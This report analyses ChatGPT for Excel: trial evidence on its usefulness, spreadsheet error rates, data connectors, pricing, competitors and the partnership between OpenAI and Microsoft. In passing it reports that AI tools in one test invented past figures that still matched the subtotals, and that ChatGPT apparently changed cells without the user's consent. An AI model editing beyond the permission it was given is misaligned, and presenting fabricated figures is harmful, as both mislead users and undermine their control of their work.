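Evidence about how well ChatGPT for Excel works in practice comes from customers' statements, practitioners' trials and studies of similar tools. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that timed people with and without it, and OpenAI has released no usage figures for it. AI often produces a first draft quickly, but there is much less evidence that it shortens the whole job.

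### Statements from Hg and Walleye Capital

OpenAI has publicised statements from two investment firms praising its technology. In OpenAI's launch post, Amr Ellabban, head of AI at Hg, said ChatGPT had "materially accelerated" the firm's research and due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying a company. He listed work ranging from financial analysis to legal review and internal memos. He gave no figures and was describing ChatGPT in general. His statement came out on the day the beta opened, so it can't reflect much experience with the add-in.

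In a statement that OpenAI supplied to VentureBeat, Daniel Swiecki of Walleye Capital said GPT-5.4 had improved accuracy by 30 percentage points on the firm's own finance and Excel tests. He linked the gain to automating model updates and scenario analysis, which is close to what the add-in does.

VentureBeat doesn't give the starting score or the number of tasks, both of which matter. A rise from 20% to 50% would leave half the answers wrong, while a rise from 65% to 95% would leave only 5% wrong. Walleye's figure is also for the model, and it is unclear from the statement whether the firm ran its tests in the Excel panel. A customer whose tests showed no improvement would also be unlikely to appear in a launch announcement.

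### Trials by finance practitioners

The most detailed trial by a finance professional took place shortly before the add-in's release, so it did not test the add-in. *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)* (Feldman, 2026) describes a trial by Matan Feldman's company, Wall Street Prep, which trains junior bankers. The company asked four AI tools to build a three-statement model of Apple and graded them as it grades its trainees. ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2 and produced a file outside Excel. Shortcut, a start-up's specialist Excel add-in, won.

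| | Time taken | Past figures, assumptions and sources, out of 10 | Overall score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | about 15 minutes | 5 | 5.9 |
| Claude | about 15 minutes | 3 | 5.5 |
| Copilot | about 25 minutes | 8 | 4.4 |
| ChatGPT | close to an hour | 7 | 2.5 |
| Top analyst | 2–3 hours | 10 | 9.4 |
| Low-rated analyst | not given | 6 | 6.4 |

The overall score makes the faster tools look better because it includes a mark for preparation and speed. Even a top analyst gets only 5 on that mark. Without it, Shortcut averages 5.3 and the low-rated analyst averages 7.1.

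Shortcut and Claude invented some of Apple's past figures. The individual lines were slightly wrong but added up to the correct subtotals, so a reviewer who checked only the subtotals would have missed the errors. ChatGPT did better on past figures but often typed in values that formulas should have calculated. On a second attempt, Shortcut made almost no mistakes with the data, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck.

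The test covered only one task. Wall Street Prep sells courses and advice on using AI in finance, so it has a reason to conclude that analysts still need training. The scores are also weak evidence about today's add-in, which has a newer model and works inside the workbook. But the false figures with correct subtotals are still relevant, whichever tool a firm uses.

Kenji Farré, who teaches Excel online, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and the specialist tool Tracelight in April 2026. He gave them five jobs, including importing a balance sheet from a PDF, comparing two workbooks and finding errors in a financial model. Two written summaries of his video of the tests contradict each other, so neither ranking is safe to rely on. Geeky Gadgets puts ChatGPT second, behind Tracelight, and calls it the fastest and most accurate at finding errors. According to HubSite 365's *Copilot vs Others in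 Excel* (2026), Claude generally led and ChatGPT was weakest on full workbooks.

According to both summaries, Copilot struggled with complex tasks and people had to correct the tools' work. Geeky Gadgets adds that ChatGPT changed cells without the user's consent during the error hunt. If that is right, the permission step OpenAI described in March did not always work as a user would expect.

Professional bodies have written more about competing products than about ChatGPT for Excel. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) published a hands-on account of Claude's Excel add-in by Stirk (2026), who says the account is neither a review nor a recommendation. In April, ICAEW's *Getting the best from Copilot with Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) advised accountants that ChatGPT works best with data and Claude with documents. That advice is about choosing a model inside Copilot,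 so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's own add-in works.

Finance staff also disagreed about these tools in an online discussion among programmers that April. They disagreed most sharply about Claude. One person called its Excel add-in fully capable of junior work, while another had tried Claude on typical banking models and several times got files that wouldn't open. Most comments about Copilot were complaints, and one commenter said it had turned many finance colleagues into AI sceptics.

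Few commenters described using ChatGPT for Excel. One, who had spent six months trying ChatGPT on spreadsheets, reported waiting 15 to 20 minutes for a basic calculator with graphs. An OpenAI engineer replied that the add-in had become much faster and would improve further, but gave no timings. The engineer added that users could choose between fast, standard and heavy thinking modes. Readers can learn about possible problems from such comments, which are mostly anonymous, but not how common those problems are.

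### Usage figures and surveys

The only public indication of the add-in's popularity is its page in Microsoft's store, which shows 31 ratings and also covers the Word and PowerPoint versions. The number of ratings is a poor measure of how many people use the add-in, because most users never rate add-ins and companies can install it for their staff.

The potential market is large. In an early 2025 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 96% of respondents in financial planning used spreadsheets for planning, according to CFO Dive. That figure covers spreadsheet use with or without AI.

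Surveys and studies of AI in finance usually cover AI as a whole. *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet* (Estrada, 2026) describes a study in which executives saw gains from AI that had not yet appeared in revenue. The executives may be noticing real improvements before these appear in the accounts, or overestimating the gains.

Accountants who used generative AI finished the monthly close, when a company finalises its books, 7.5 days sooner and supported 55% more clients a week than non-users, according to a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie reported in WICPA's *AI can cut monthly financial close time by 7.5 days, study finds* (2026). The difference in client numbers may partly reflect who adopts AI, since accountants with many clients have more reason to use it.

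In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu used the data company FactSet's 2023 launch of an AI platform as a natural experiment to study analysts who forecast company results. The analysts' reports drew on 40% more distinct sources and became more timely, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. The researchers think the richer mix of good and bad news was harder to turn into a single forecast. A spreadsheet assistant could cause the same problem if it gave an analyst six scenarios to choose from.

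### Experiments that compared people with and without AI

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest controlled experiment, which took place at the Central Bank of Ireland. The 143 staff who took part chose either a document task or a data task, and the researchers then randomly gave some of them an AI tool based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In the data task, participants answered questions about a large insurance dataset. Those without AI had an Excel file with pivot tables, and those with AI used a web application.

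| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data task: average score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data task: time | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Document task: average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Document task: average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |

The AI group scored 12% lower on the data task and saved no significant time. The scores are more trustworthy than the times, because the graders didn't know who had used AI, while participants reported their own times. The comparison also put the AI group at a disadvantage, because the other group had ready-made pivot tables that had already done some of the work. ChatGPT for Excel gives analysts a much better model than the one tested, alongside Excel's own functions. Even so, AI helped staff with the document task and lowered scores on the data task, so time saved reading reports can't be used to predict time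 saved on spreadsheets.

A British government trial of Copilot found similar results, but its evidence was weaker. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. About 300 people consented to the use of their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Fudzilla reports that Copilot made Excel analysis slower and less accurate. But only six Copilot users and five colleagues without it took part in the observed tasks, so one person's poor performance could have changed the result. Data analysis made up 48 of the roughly 1,400 uses that users recorded in their diaries.

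72% of respondents were satisfied with Copilot, but the department found no evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity. A tool can satisfy users without making them more productive if it makes work more pleasant, or saves minutes that they spend on something of little value.

Two experiments from 2026 had people use AI agents inside Excel, but neither included a group working without one. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had 24 people work with and without a mode in which the agent asks questions and agrees a plan with the user before editing. People preferred the planning mode and needed fewer rounds of refinement, but the researchers found no notable differences in the finished workbooks. OpenAI also recommends asking for a plan before a big edit, which may save some back-and-forth, but the user still has to check the result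 as carefully.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that made all its changes at once with one that paused after each important step. The 16 participants, mostly graduate students, completed about half the subtasks with either agent (50% and 53%). With the pausing agent, they explained the agent's work in more depth and sent shorter prompts, and some said they noticed errors they would have missed in a finished workbook. Users of ChatGPT for Excel can imitate the pauses by requesting one sheet or one calculation at a time.

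### How often people make mistakes in spreadsheets

The fairest comparison for an AI-built workbook is the spreadsheets people build themselves, which often contain mistakes. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that seven field audits of 367 spreadsheets from real organisations found errors in 24%. That average is probably far too low, because most of the older audits used methods that would miss the majority of errors, and some counted only large ones. The most recent audits generally used better methods and found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010) cites a 1998 tally by the researcher Ray Panko in which 94% of 88 spreadsheets contained errors.

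The consultancy KPMG found major errors in 95% of financial models. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) repeats that result without giving a sample size, so the figure deserves less weight.

Such high percentages don't require careless workers, since small error rates add up here as they do in AI-built workbooks. For n unique formulas, of which a share p is wrong, *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives:

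Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A formula copied across 60 monthly columns counts once. Field audits have found errors in between 0.38% and 2.5% of cells. Using those rates for formulas gives:

| Unique formulas | Chance of an error at 0.38% | Chance of an error at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 40% |
| 100 | 32% | 92% |
| 500 | 85% | almost 100% |

Many of these errors do little harm. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) describes an audit of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. The researchers discussed each suspected error with the person who had built the file and measured the effect of correcting it. Many corrections changed the results little or not at all, and devastating errors were rare. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two senior spreadsheet auditors separately gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain "show stopper"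 errors. At that rate, a bank with 1,000 important workbooks would still have about 50 with a serious fault.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the AI pass rates. The auditors looked at workbooks already in use, which colleagues may have corrected over the years, while the AI tests marked first drafts against a long list of requirements. Most of the audits are also more than 20 years old. Still, they show that a bank shouldn't assume a workbook is right just because a person built it. Hard-coded values, one of the AI tools' worst faults, also appear in people's work. *MBABench* criticised the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for them, and the audit of 25 spreadsheets found many numbers typed into formulas.

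### Whether checking cancels out the time saved

An AI-built workbook needs at least the review that a good firm would give a junior analyst's work, plus extra checks for errors that people rarely make. If a junior mistyped one number while copying Apple's accounts, the subtotal would usually disagree with the published one. The false figures in Feldman's trial added up to the published subtotals, so a reviewer would have to compare every line with the source.

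Spot checks are less reliable than they seem. If five of a workbook's 500 unique formulas are wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. It makes more sense to check every formula that feeds an important result.

Feldman's strong analyst needed about two and a half hours for the Apple model, and ChatGPT needed about one. Extra checking and repairs can therefore take an hour and a half before the time saved is gone, or longer if the analyst does other work while waiting. Claude took 15 minutes, which leaves two and a quarter hours. Checking and repairing a low-scoring draft could easily take that long in either case.

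Feldman found that auditing the historical data cell by cell would take longer than entering it by hand. To check a number, the analyst has to find it in the company's accounts, and typing it in then takes only a few more seconds. Feldman recommends giving the AI tool the accounts, which should reduce mistakes, but the analyst still has to compare the figures.

The add-in is more likely to save time when the answer is easier to check than to find. If ChatGPT traces an error through eight sheets to one empty column, the user can confirm it in a minute. A new forecast with hundreds of formulas offers no such shortcut, and a user who knows the business but didn't build the workbook may need a while just to understand it. (Building it oneself doesn't guarantee that either. In a 1994 study of ten spreadsheet developers, which *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* describes, they struggled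 to explain parts of their own work.)

Users may also save time by checking less. In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, 69% of participants said they normally double-check AI calculations by hand, but one participant who had come to trust the step-by-step agent no longer felt the need to be as thorough. A firm that measures only how quickly staff finish their workbooks would count this as a productivity gain, even if more errors reached its clients. A useful trial of ChatGPT for Excel would have to time the first draft, the checking and the repairs, and count the remaining errors.

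## Why OpenAI went after finance and office work

Finance firms have well-paid staff who work in spreadsheets and already pay for data, which makes them attractive customers for an AI company. OpenAI also had to catch up with Anthropic, which had been selling a finance version of its AI model, Claude, since July 2025 and overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in 2026. Business customers now bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of that comes from finance or from the Excel add-in.

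### What came with the add-in

In March, OpenAI released connectors to five companies that sell information to investors and lenders. Moody's rates how likely borrowers are to repay. Dow Jones Factiva is a news archive, MT Newswires reports on markets, MSCI sells data on indexes and investment risk, and Third Bridge sells interviews with industry experts. ChatGPT could also use data from S&P Global, the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) and Daloopa, which extracts figures from company accounts. OpenAI named FactSet, a large data provider, at the top of its launch post but listed it further down as "coming soon".

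The package also included skills for four common finance tasks, according to VentureBeat: earnings previews, comparable-company analysis, discounted cash flow valuations and drafts of investment memos. A comparable-company analysis values a business by the prices of similar ones. If three competitors sell for 8, 9 and 10 times their yearly profit, a company with a profit of $50 million might be worth about $450 million. The result depends heavily on which competitors the analyst picks and which year's profit they use. A skill can fix those choices so that analysts at the same firm value a company the same way.

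The Excel panel comes with skills for financial modelling and corporate finance formatting. OpenAI doesn't say whether these include the four March skills.

### How connectors help with a credit memo

A credit memo is a document in which a bank's staff recommend whether to make a loan. Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow $20 million. The analyst needs facts from three places:

| What the analyst needs | Where it comes from | Answer in this example |
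|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation | Company filings, through a data provider | $12 million |
| Existing debt | Company filings, through a data provider | $30 million |
| Credit rating | Moody's | Just below investment grade |
| The bank's limit for borrowers with that rating | The bank's own database | Debt of up to 4 times earnings |

With the new loan, the company's debt would be $50 million, or about 4.2 times its earnings. That is above the bank's limit, so the analyst would have to recommend a smaller loan or ask for an exception.

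Most of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the linking standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI later adopted. In this example, it would work roughly like this:

1. Each data provider runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools. One tool might look up a company's credit rating.
2. ChatGPT gives the model descriptions of the available tools along with the analyst's request.
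3. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, such as the manufacturer's name.
4. The server checks what the analyst is allowed to see and returns the rating.
5. The model reads the answer and decides what to look up next.

The bank can build its own MCP server for the last row of the table. A shared standard saves a lot of work because a provider can use the same server for several AI products. Four AI companies and 50 data providers might need 200 separate links without MCP, but with it they need about 54 pieces of software, one for each company. S&P Global's AI unit, Kensho, built an MCP server so that Claude could use S&P's data (S&P Global, 2025), eight months before OpenAI launched the Excel beta.

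A long list of tools can also cause problems because the descriptions take up space in the model's context window. For developers, OpenAI let GPT-5.4 search for a tool and load its description only when needed. VentureBeat reported that this cut token use by 47% on 250 test tasks with 36 MCP servers, without reducing accuracy. OpenAI hasn't said whether the Excel panel works the same way.

Since April, the analyst has been able to gather these facts from the Excel panel. But OpenAI limits access to what each data source allows that user to see, so a bank that doesn't pay for Moody's data can't expect to get it through the connector.

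Connectors save time on searching and copying, but they don't guarantee that the figures agree. EMARKETER's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT tools for financial services* cites a survey in which nearly 40% of finance professionals said data sets from different sources didn't match, and 36% combined data from several platforms by hand. In the example, a provider that hadn't yet added the latest accounts might return last year's earnings of $14 million. The debt would then appear to be only 3.6 times earnings, so the loan would seem to fit the bank's rules. It therefore makes sense to ask ChatGPT to put each figure's date and source beside it in the workbook.

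### Why finance staff are attractive customers

The former bankers who trained OpenAI's models earned $150 an hour. At that rate, a $20 monthly Plus subscription costs as much as eight minutes of work, and the $200 Pro plan costs as much as 80 minutes. A firm therefore doesn't need to save much time to cover the subscription, even after subtracting the time spent checking the output.

The cost of running the model is also small by comparison. When GPT-5.4 came out, developers paid $2.50 per million tokens for text the model read and $15 per million for text it wrote. If it read 200,000 tokens from a workbook and wrote 20,000, that would cost:

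0.2 × $2.50 + 0.02 × $15 = $0.80

An agent may have to reread the workbook during a task. If it read those 200,000 tokens ten times, the task would cost $5.30, or about two minutes of the banker's pay. Add-in customers pay under different terms, so this shows only the rough scale of the cost. An hour spent checking the result would cost $150.

Spreadsheets are also a convenient place to sell an agent. The files already contain the assumptions and formulas it needs, and OpenAI doesn't have to persuade a bank to move its work into a new program. Firms already buy data and software for individual analysts, so a paid assistant is a familiar kind of purchase.

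Finance is one of three fields for which OpenAI has chosen to build special products, along with cybersecurity and software engineering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters this in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). But OpenAI never limited the Excel add-in to finance. A shop manager can use it for a stock list, and most features that help a banker, such as formula tracing, help the shop manager too. Finance gives OpenAI demanding customers who can pay, and OpenAI can later offer the same product to office workers in general.

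### How OpenAI charges for the add-in

Organisations had nearly three months to try the add-in before their free preview ended on 2 June. Administrators can now buy more credits and monitor how many their staff use.

A free preview gives employees time to build the tool into their routines before the finance department sees a bill. OpenAI also learns how much computing power real workbooks need, which probably helped when it switched its largest customers to token-based charges in July.

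Keeping a limited free version for individuals also makes sense as a way to win business customers. When OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had one million business customers, it said companies adopted ChatGPT faster because so many people already knew it from personal use. Someone who has used the free add-in for a household budget may ask for it at work.

Subscriptions alone would add little to OpenAI's revenue. A million finance workers paying $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, or about half a percent of OpenAI's current annualized revenue of about $50 billion. At $200 a month, they would bring in $2.4 billion, or about 5%. OpenAI therefore has good reason to charge heavy users for what they use and to sell banks a more expensive product.

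### OpenAI's business customers and revenue

OpenAI (2026) said in August that its products reached more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. Its count of one million the previous November included every organisation that paid for business use, whether through ChatGPT or by building OpenAI's models into other software. Such a total counts a two-person accountancy firm the same as a global bank, so it is a poor measure of how well OpenAI is doing in finance.

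Revenue is a better measure. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.7 billion in the second, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and now made up half the total, as 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, reported. This allows a rough estimate of where the growth came from:

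| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Consumers | $4.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |

The figures imply that consumer revenue grew about 19%, which is consistent with the 20% that Friar gave. Business customers accounted for about three-quarters of the overall increase in revenue.

Friar attributed the growth to coding and cybersecurity products and a business agent platform called Dots. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also mentions steep price cuts and new models. Little of the growth should therefore be credited to the spreadsheet add-in.

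In the third quarter, OpenAI was still spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Growth has since slowed. At the end of November, its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. This annual rate is an informal figure that companies calculate in different ways, usually by extending the revenue of a month or another short period to a year.

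Pressure for business sales has affected how OpenAI is run. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had reorganised the company around those sales and closed what it called "side quests", including the video app Sora. OpenAI also replaced its chief revenue officer after less than a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company told staff in December to concentrate on short-term revenue rather than on gaining users. If that affects the add-in, free users might see tighter limits, though OpenAI has not announced any.

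### Anthropic was there first

Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. It combined Claude with data from FactSet, PitchBook and Morningstar for customers who already subscribed to them (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Courts Finance Industry With New AI Tools*, 2025). According to Banking Dive, Anthropic aimed it at work including due diligence, financial modelling and investment memos. OpenAI later targeted much the same work.

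Later that year, Anthropic added Claude for Excel, a side panel that reads and edits workbooks, initially for 1,000 users. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* also announced skills for comparable-company analysis and discounted cash flow models, and connectors to Moody's, MT Newswires and, through another provider, Third Bridge. So Anthropic already offered three of the five data sources that OpenAI added in March 2026. The other two, Factiva and MSCI, were not in Anthropic's announcement.

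This makes OpenAI's March launch look more like an effort to catch up than a new idea. The data can't give either company much of a lasting advantage, because providers such as S&P Global and LSEG are willing to work with both. EMARKETER judged in March that Anthropic seemed more established in finance. In May, Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) called Anthropic the dominant AI provider on Wall Street, though it gave no market shares.

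On 5 May, the day OpenAI opened its add-in to every plan, Anthropic released ten agents for finance jobs such as building client presentations and reviewing valuations. FactSet's shares fell as much as 8.1% after the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). Investors seem to have feared that the agents would take business from data companies, even those that supply data to Anthropic.

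xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, followed on 20 July with an Excel add-in for its model Grok. In xAI's *Grok for Excel* (2026), the company promises formulas from plain-English descriptions, scenarios, and answers that cite cells. These are all things that ChatGPT and Claude could already do. Hale (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*, did not seem convinced that anyone needed it.

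| | ChatGPT for Excel | Claude for Excel | Grok for Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | All, including a limited free version | Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise | The add-in is free to install |
| Other office programs | PowerPoint, Word and Google Sheets | PowerPoint, Word and Outlook | PowerPoint and Word |
| Outside data | Financial data providers and a firm's own systems | Financial data providers and other connected sources | Web search, email, SharePoint and Google Drive |
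| Charges for use | Plan limits or credits | The limits of the user's Claude plan | Not stated in the launch post |

ChatGPT has the widest reach among individuals because it has a free version and works in Google Sheets. Claude has an advantage with some large firms. A bank that already buys AI models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can run Claude's add-in through that service without giving each employee a Claude account, which may be easier to approve than a new supplier.

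Anthropic also lets a single conversation cover an open workbook, a presentation, a document and an inbox, so an analyst who changes a forecast in Excel can ask Claude to update the matching slide without explaining the change again. But Claude for Excel doesn't follow an organisation's own data retention settings, and its activity doesn't appear in Enterprise audit logs. Those gaps might matter more to a bank's compliance department than the shared conversation does.

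Grok is the weakest of the three for finance work, judging by how they are advertised. SpaceXAI says in its store listing that the agent can build "powerful financial models", but the launch post mentions no connectors to financial data providers. A user could still download the data and paste it in.

The price of an add-in matters less than the table may suggest. A firm that pays an analyst $150 an hour would gain more from an assistant that saves 15 minutes of checking a week than from one that costs $20 less a month. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a clear lead in saving checking time in the outside tests.

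### What ChatGPT for Financial Services adds

On 10 September 2026, nearly fourteen months after Anthropic's finance launch, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks and investment firms. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and builds on ChatGPT Work. OpenAI developed it with Morgan Stanley and Evercore, a smaller investment bank, so it began with investment banking and research on shares.

The biggest addition is built-in data from Daloopa, PitchBook, Crunchbase and LSEG News on subjects such as company accounts, earnings calls and private companies. Banks don't have to sign separate contracts or set up connectors to use it. OpenAI keeps the data on its own servers, which lets it improve how the model searches and link a figure to the exact passage it came from.

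This is useful for figures that require judgement. Companies often report adjusted earnings, which leave out costs they consider unusual. Suppose a company earned $40 million but adds back $3 million for closing a factory, and a buyer would pay ten times earnings. The adjustment raises the price by $30 million. If the company closes a factory almost every year, the buyer should probably reject the adjustment. An analyst who can open the note behind the figure has a chance to notice that the closures are routine.

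OpenAI is working with S&P Capital IQ, LSEG, MSCI, Factiva and Moody's on shared sign-in for data that banks already buy, so that each provider can recognise subscribers who have logged in to ChatGPT. It has also tuned some popular connectors, including those to S&P Global and FactSet. OpenAI admits that MCP connectors for financial data can be "challenging" to use effectively, which suggests that the connectors it had promoted since March didn't always work smoothly.

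Some of the other additions are about fitting into a bank's routines:

- Administrators can upload the firm's Excel, Word and PowerPoint templates, so a new analyst starts with the right format.
- Users can choose low, medium or high effort. Higher effort uses more tokens and costs more, but may give better results.
- A firm can set up separate workspaces to keep information apart, for example between bankers advising on a takeover and colleagues who write research on the same company.

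Turley said OpenAI hoped it would be "the one product" that large banks need. For now, only institutions that OpenAI considers eligible can buy it, and they also need ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI lists no price in its launch post. A small investment firm may have to make do with the add-in and its own data subscriptions.

### An office suite or a layer on top of one

With these releases, OpenAI might be building an office suite that could replace Microsoft's, or it might be adding an assistant that works across other companies' software without replacing it.

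Some of OpenAI's products point towards an office suite. ChatGPT Work can create documents, spreadsheets and presentations without the user opening Excel, Word or PowerPoint. ChatGPT for Financial Services can build web dashboards, which could replace some spreadsheet work. A banker could move a slider to change a growth rate and watch the forecast update, instead of typing the new rate into a cell. Joseph Kim, who leads the finance product, told reporters that his team wanted "new ways of doing the work", according to Forlini.

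But a dashboard would be a poor substitute for many financial models, because its calculations sit in program code, which few bankers can check as easily as workbook formulas. Dashboards seem better suited to presenting a finished model or exploring a few assumptions in a meeting.

The evidence that OpenAI is building a layer on top of Office is stronger. The Excel add-in doesn't work without Excel, and even Codex needs the add-in to edit an open workbook, so a bank that bought everything OpenAI offers for finance would still need its Office licences. ChatGPT for Financial Services fills in a bank's existing Office templates and connects to more than 50 outside services, including the file storage company Box. OpenAI has also extended its add-ins to PowerPoint and Word, which suggests it doesn't expect customers to drop those programs soon.

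Data providers may have more to worry about than spreadsheet makers. If analysts look up figures in ChatGPT, they have less reason to open the provider's own program, and the provider becomes a supplier that users rarely see. That could weaken its position in price negotiations, especially if OpenAI offers similar data from a competitor. EMARKETER nevertheless expected AI companies and data providers to work together rather than replace each other, and so far they mostly have.

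OpenAI also takes a risk by building on other companies' software. After Microsoft updated its office programs on Windows in September and October, some users of Anthropic's Claude add-in lost their chat history and uploaded skills. Anthropic couldn't fix this alone and was still working on it with Microsoft in November.

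## What the add-in means for OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft earns money when a firm buys ChatGPT, but it might take in about six times as much if the firm bought Copilot instead. It also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, rents computing power to it, and controls both Excel and the store where users get the add-in. Microsoft therefore has reasons both to help the add-in and to hold it back. Since March, it has let OpenAI extend the add-in to PowerPoint and Word, and has given Copilot many of the same finance features.

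### Microsoft's four roles

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of March 2026 and had paid in $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to its quarterly report. The stake was still 27% in Microsoft's annual report for the year to June, according to *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, on the Polish technology site CentrumXP. Microsoft valued the stake at about $135 billion in October 2025, which implies that OpenAI as a whole was worth $500 billion. About 27% of any value the add-in adds to OpenAI would therefore belong to Microsoft.

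Microsoft is also OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, through its cloud business, Azure. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI, including revenue from Azure services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, CentrumXP reports. OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. In the quarter to September alone, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also $10 billion. It could bring Microsoft this much only because it was spending more than twice what it took in.

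Then there is Excel. Microsoft owns the program, the interface through which add-ins change cells, and the store that lists them.

Finally, Microsoft sells Copilot. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had passed 30 million paid seats, each a licence for one user.

### The contract when the beta opened

In March 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft were working under an agreement from October 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that they would continue to "benefit mutually from each other's growth", according to TheFly's *Microsoft CEO says seeing increasing demand and diffusion across AI platform*.

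Under the agreement, OpenAI could offer its API products only on Azure, except to US national security customers, but it could run its other products on any cloud, according to a copy of Microsoft's announcement on invest24. ChatGPT for Excel seems to be one of those other products, because people use it as a finished product rather than building software on it. The agreement therefore probably didn't require the add-in to run on Azure, even in March.

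OpenAI also had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Microsoft had exclusive access to OpenAI's technology until then, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). The Azure-only rule for API products was also due to end then. OpenAI had promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, but Microsoft had given up its right to the first offer on OpenAI's future computing contracts.

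In February, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business became the only outside distributor of OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* cites a March Financial Times report that Microsoft considered suing both companies for breach of its exclusive cloud partnership with OpenAI. Foley notes that Microsoft never sued.

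In April, CNBC obtained a memo to staff from Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer. Quartz, citing CNBC, reported that Dresser called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but said it had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". For many customers, Dresser added, that meant Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several companies. Dresser called demand for OpenAI's offering there "frankly staggering", according to the passages in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Those passages contain no sales figures, and a revenue chief has reason to sound excited about a new sales channel.

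The complaint was about clouds. In spreadsheets, OpenAI was already reaching customers where they worked, which happened to be inside a Microsoft program.

### What changed on 27 April

Two weeks after Axios reported on the memo, the companies announced new terms. OpenAI (2026) lists them in its own announcement:

| | In March 2026 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, with rights lasting to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
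| Where OpenAI can sell | API products on Azure only until AGI (except to US national security customers), other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| What OpenAI pays Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
| What Microsoft pays OpenAI | A share of revenue | No share of revenue |

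The licence lets Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models in Copilot in Excel for another six years, in direct competition with OpenAI's own add-in. The licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can also license the same technology to other companies.

OpenAI can now use any cloud, which may eventually help the add-in too. It could let banks run the add-in through Amazon's cloud, as Anthropic does with its own Excel add-in, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

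Microsoft gets a share of the price when a firm buys ChatGPT, but OpenAI no longer gets a share when a firm buys Copilot and its staff choose an OpenAI model there. This gives OpenAI a stronger reason to win spreadsheet users through its own add-in, even when they could use the same model in Copilot.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't state the percentage, but Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives it as 20%. Neither company has published the cap. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI could owe at most $40 billion from the start of 2027. With yearly revenue of $50 billion, it would pay $10 billion a year and reach the cap at the end of 2030. With $100 billion a year, it would reach the cap in two years. Selling more subscriptions would bring Microsoft its money sooner but would not increase the total.

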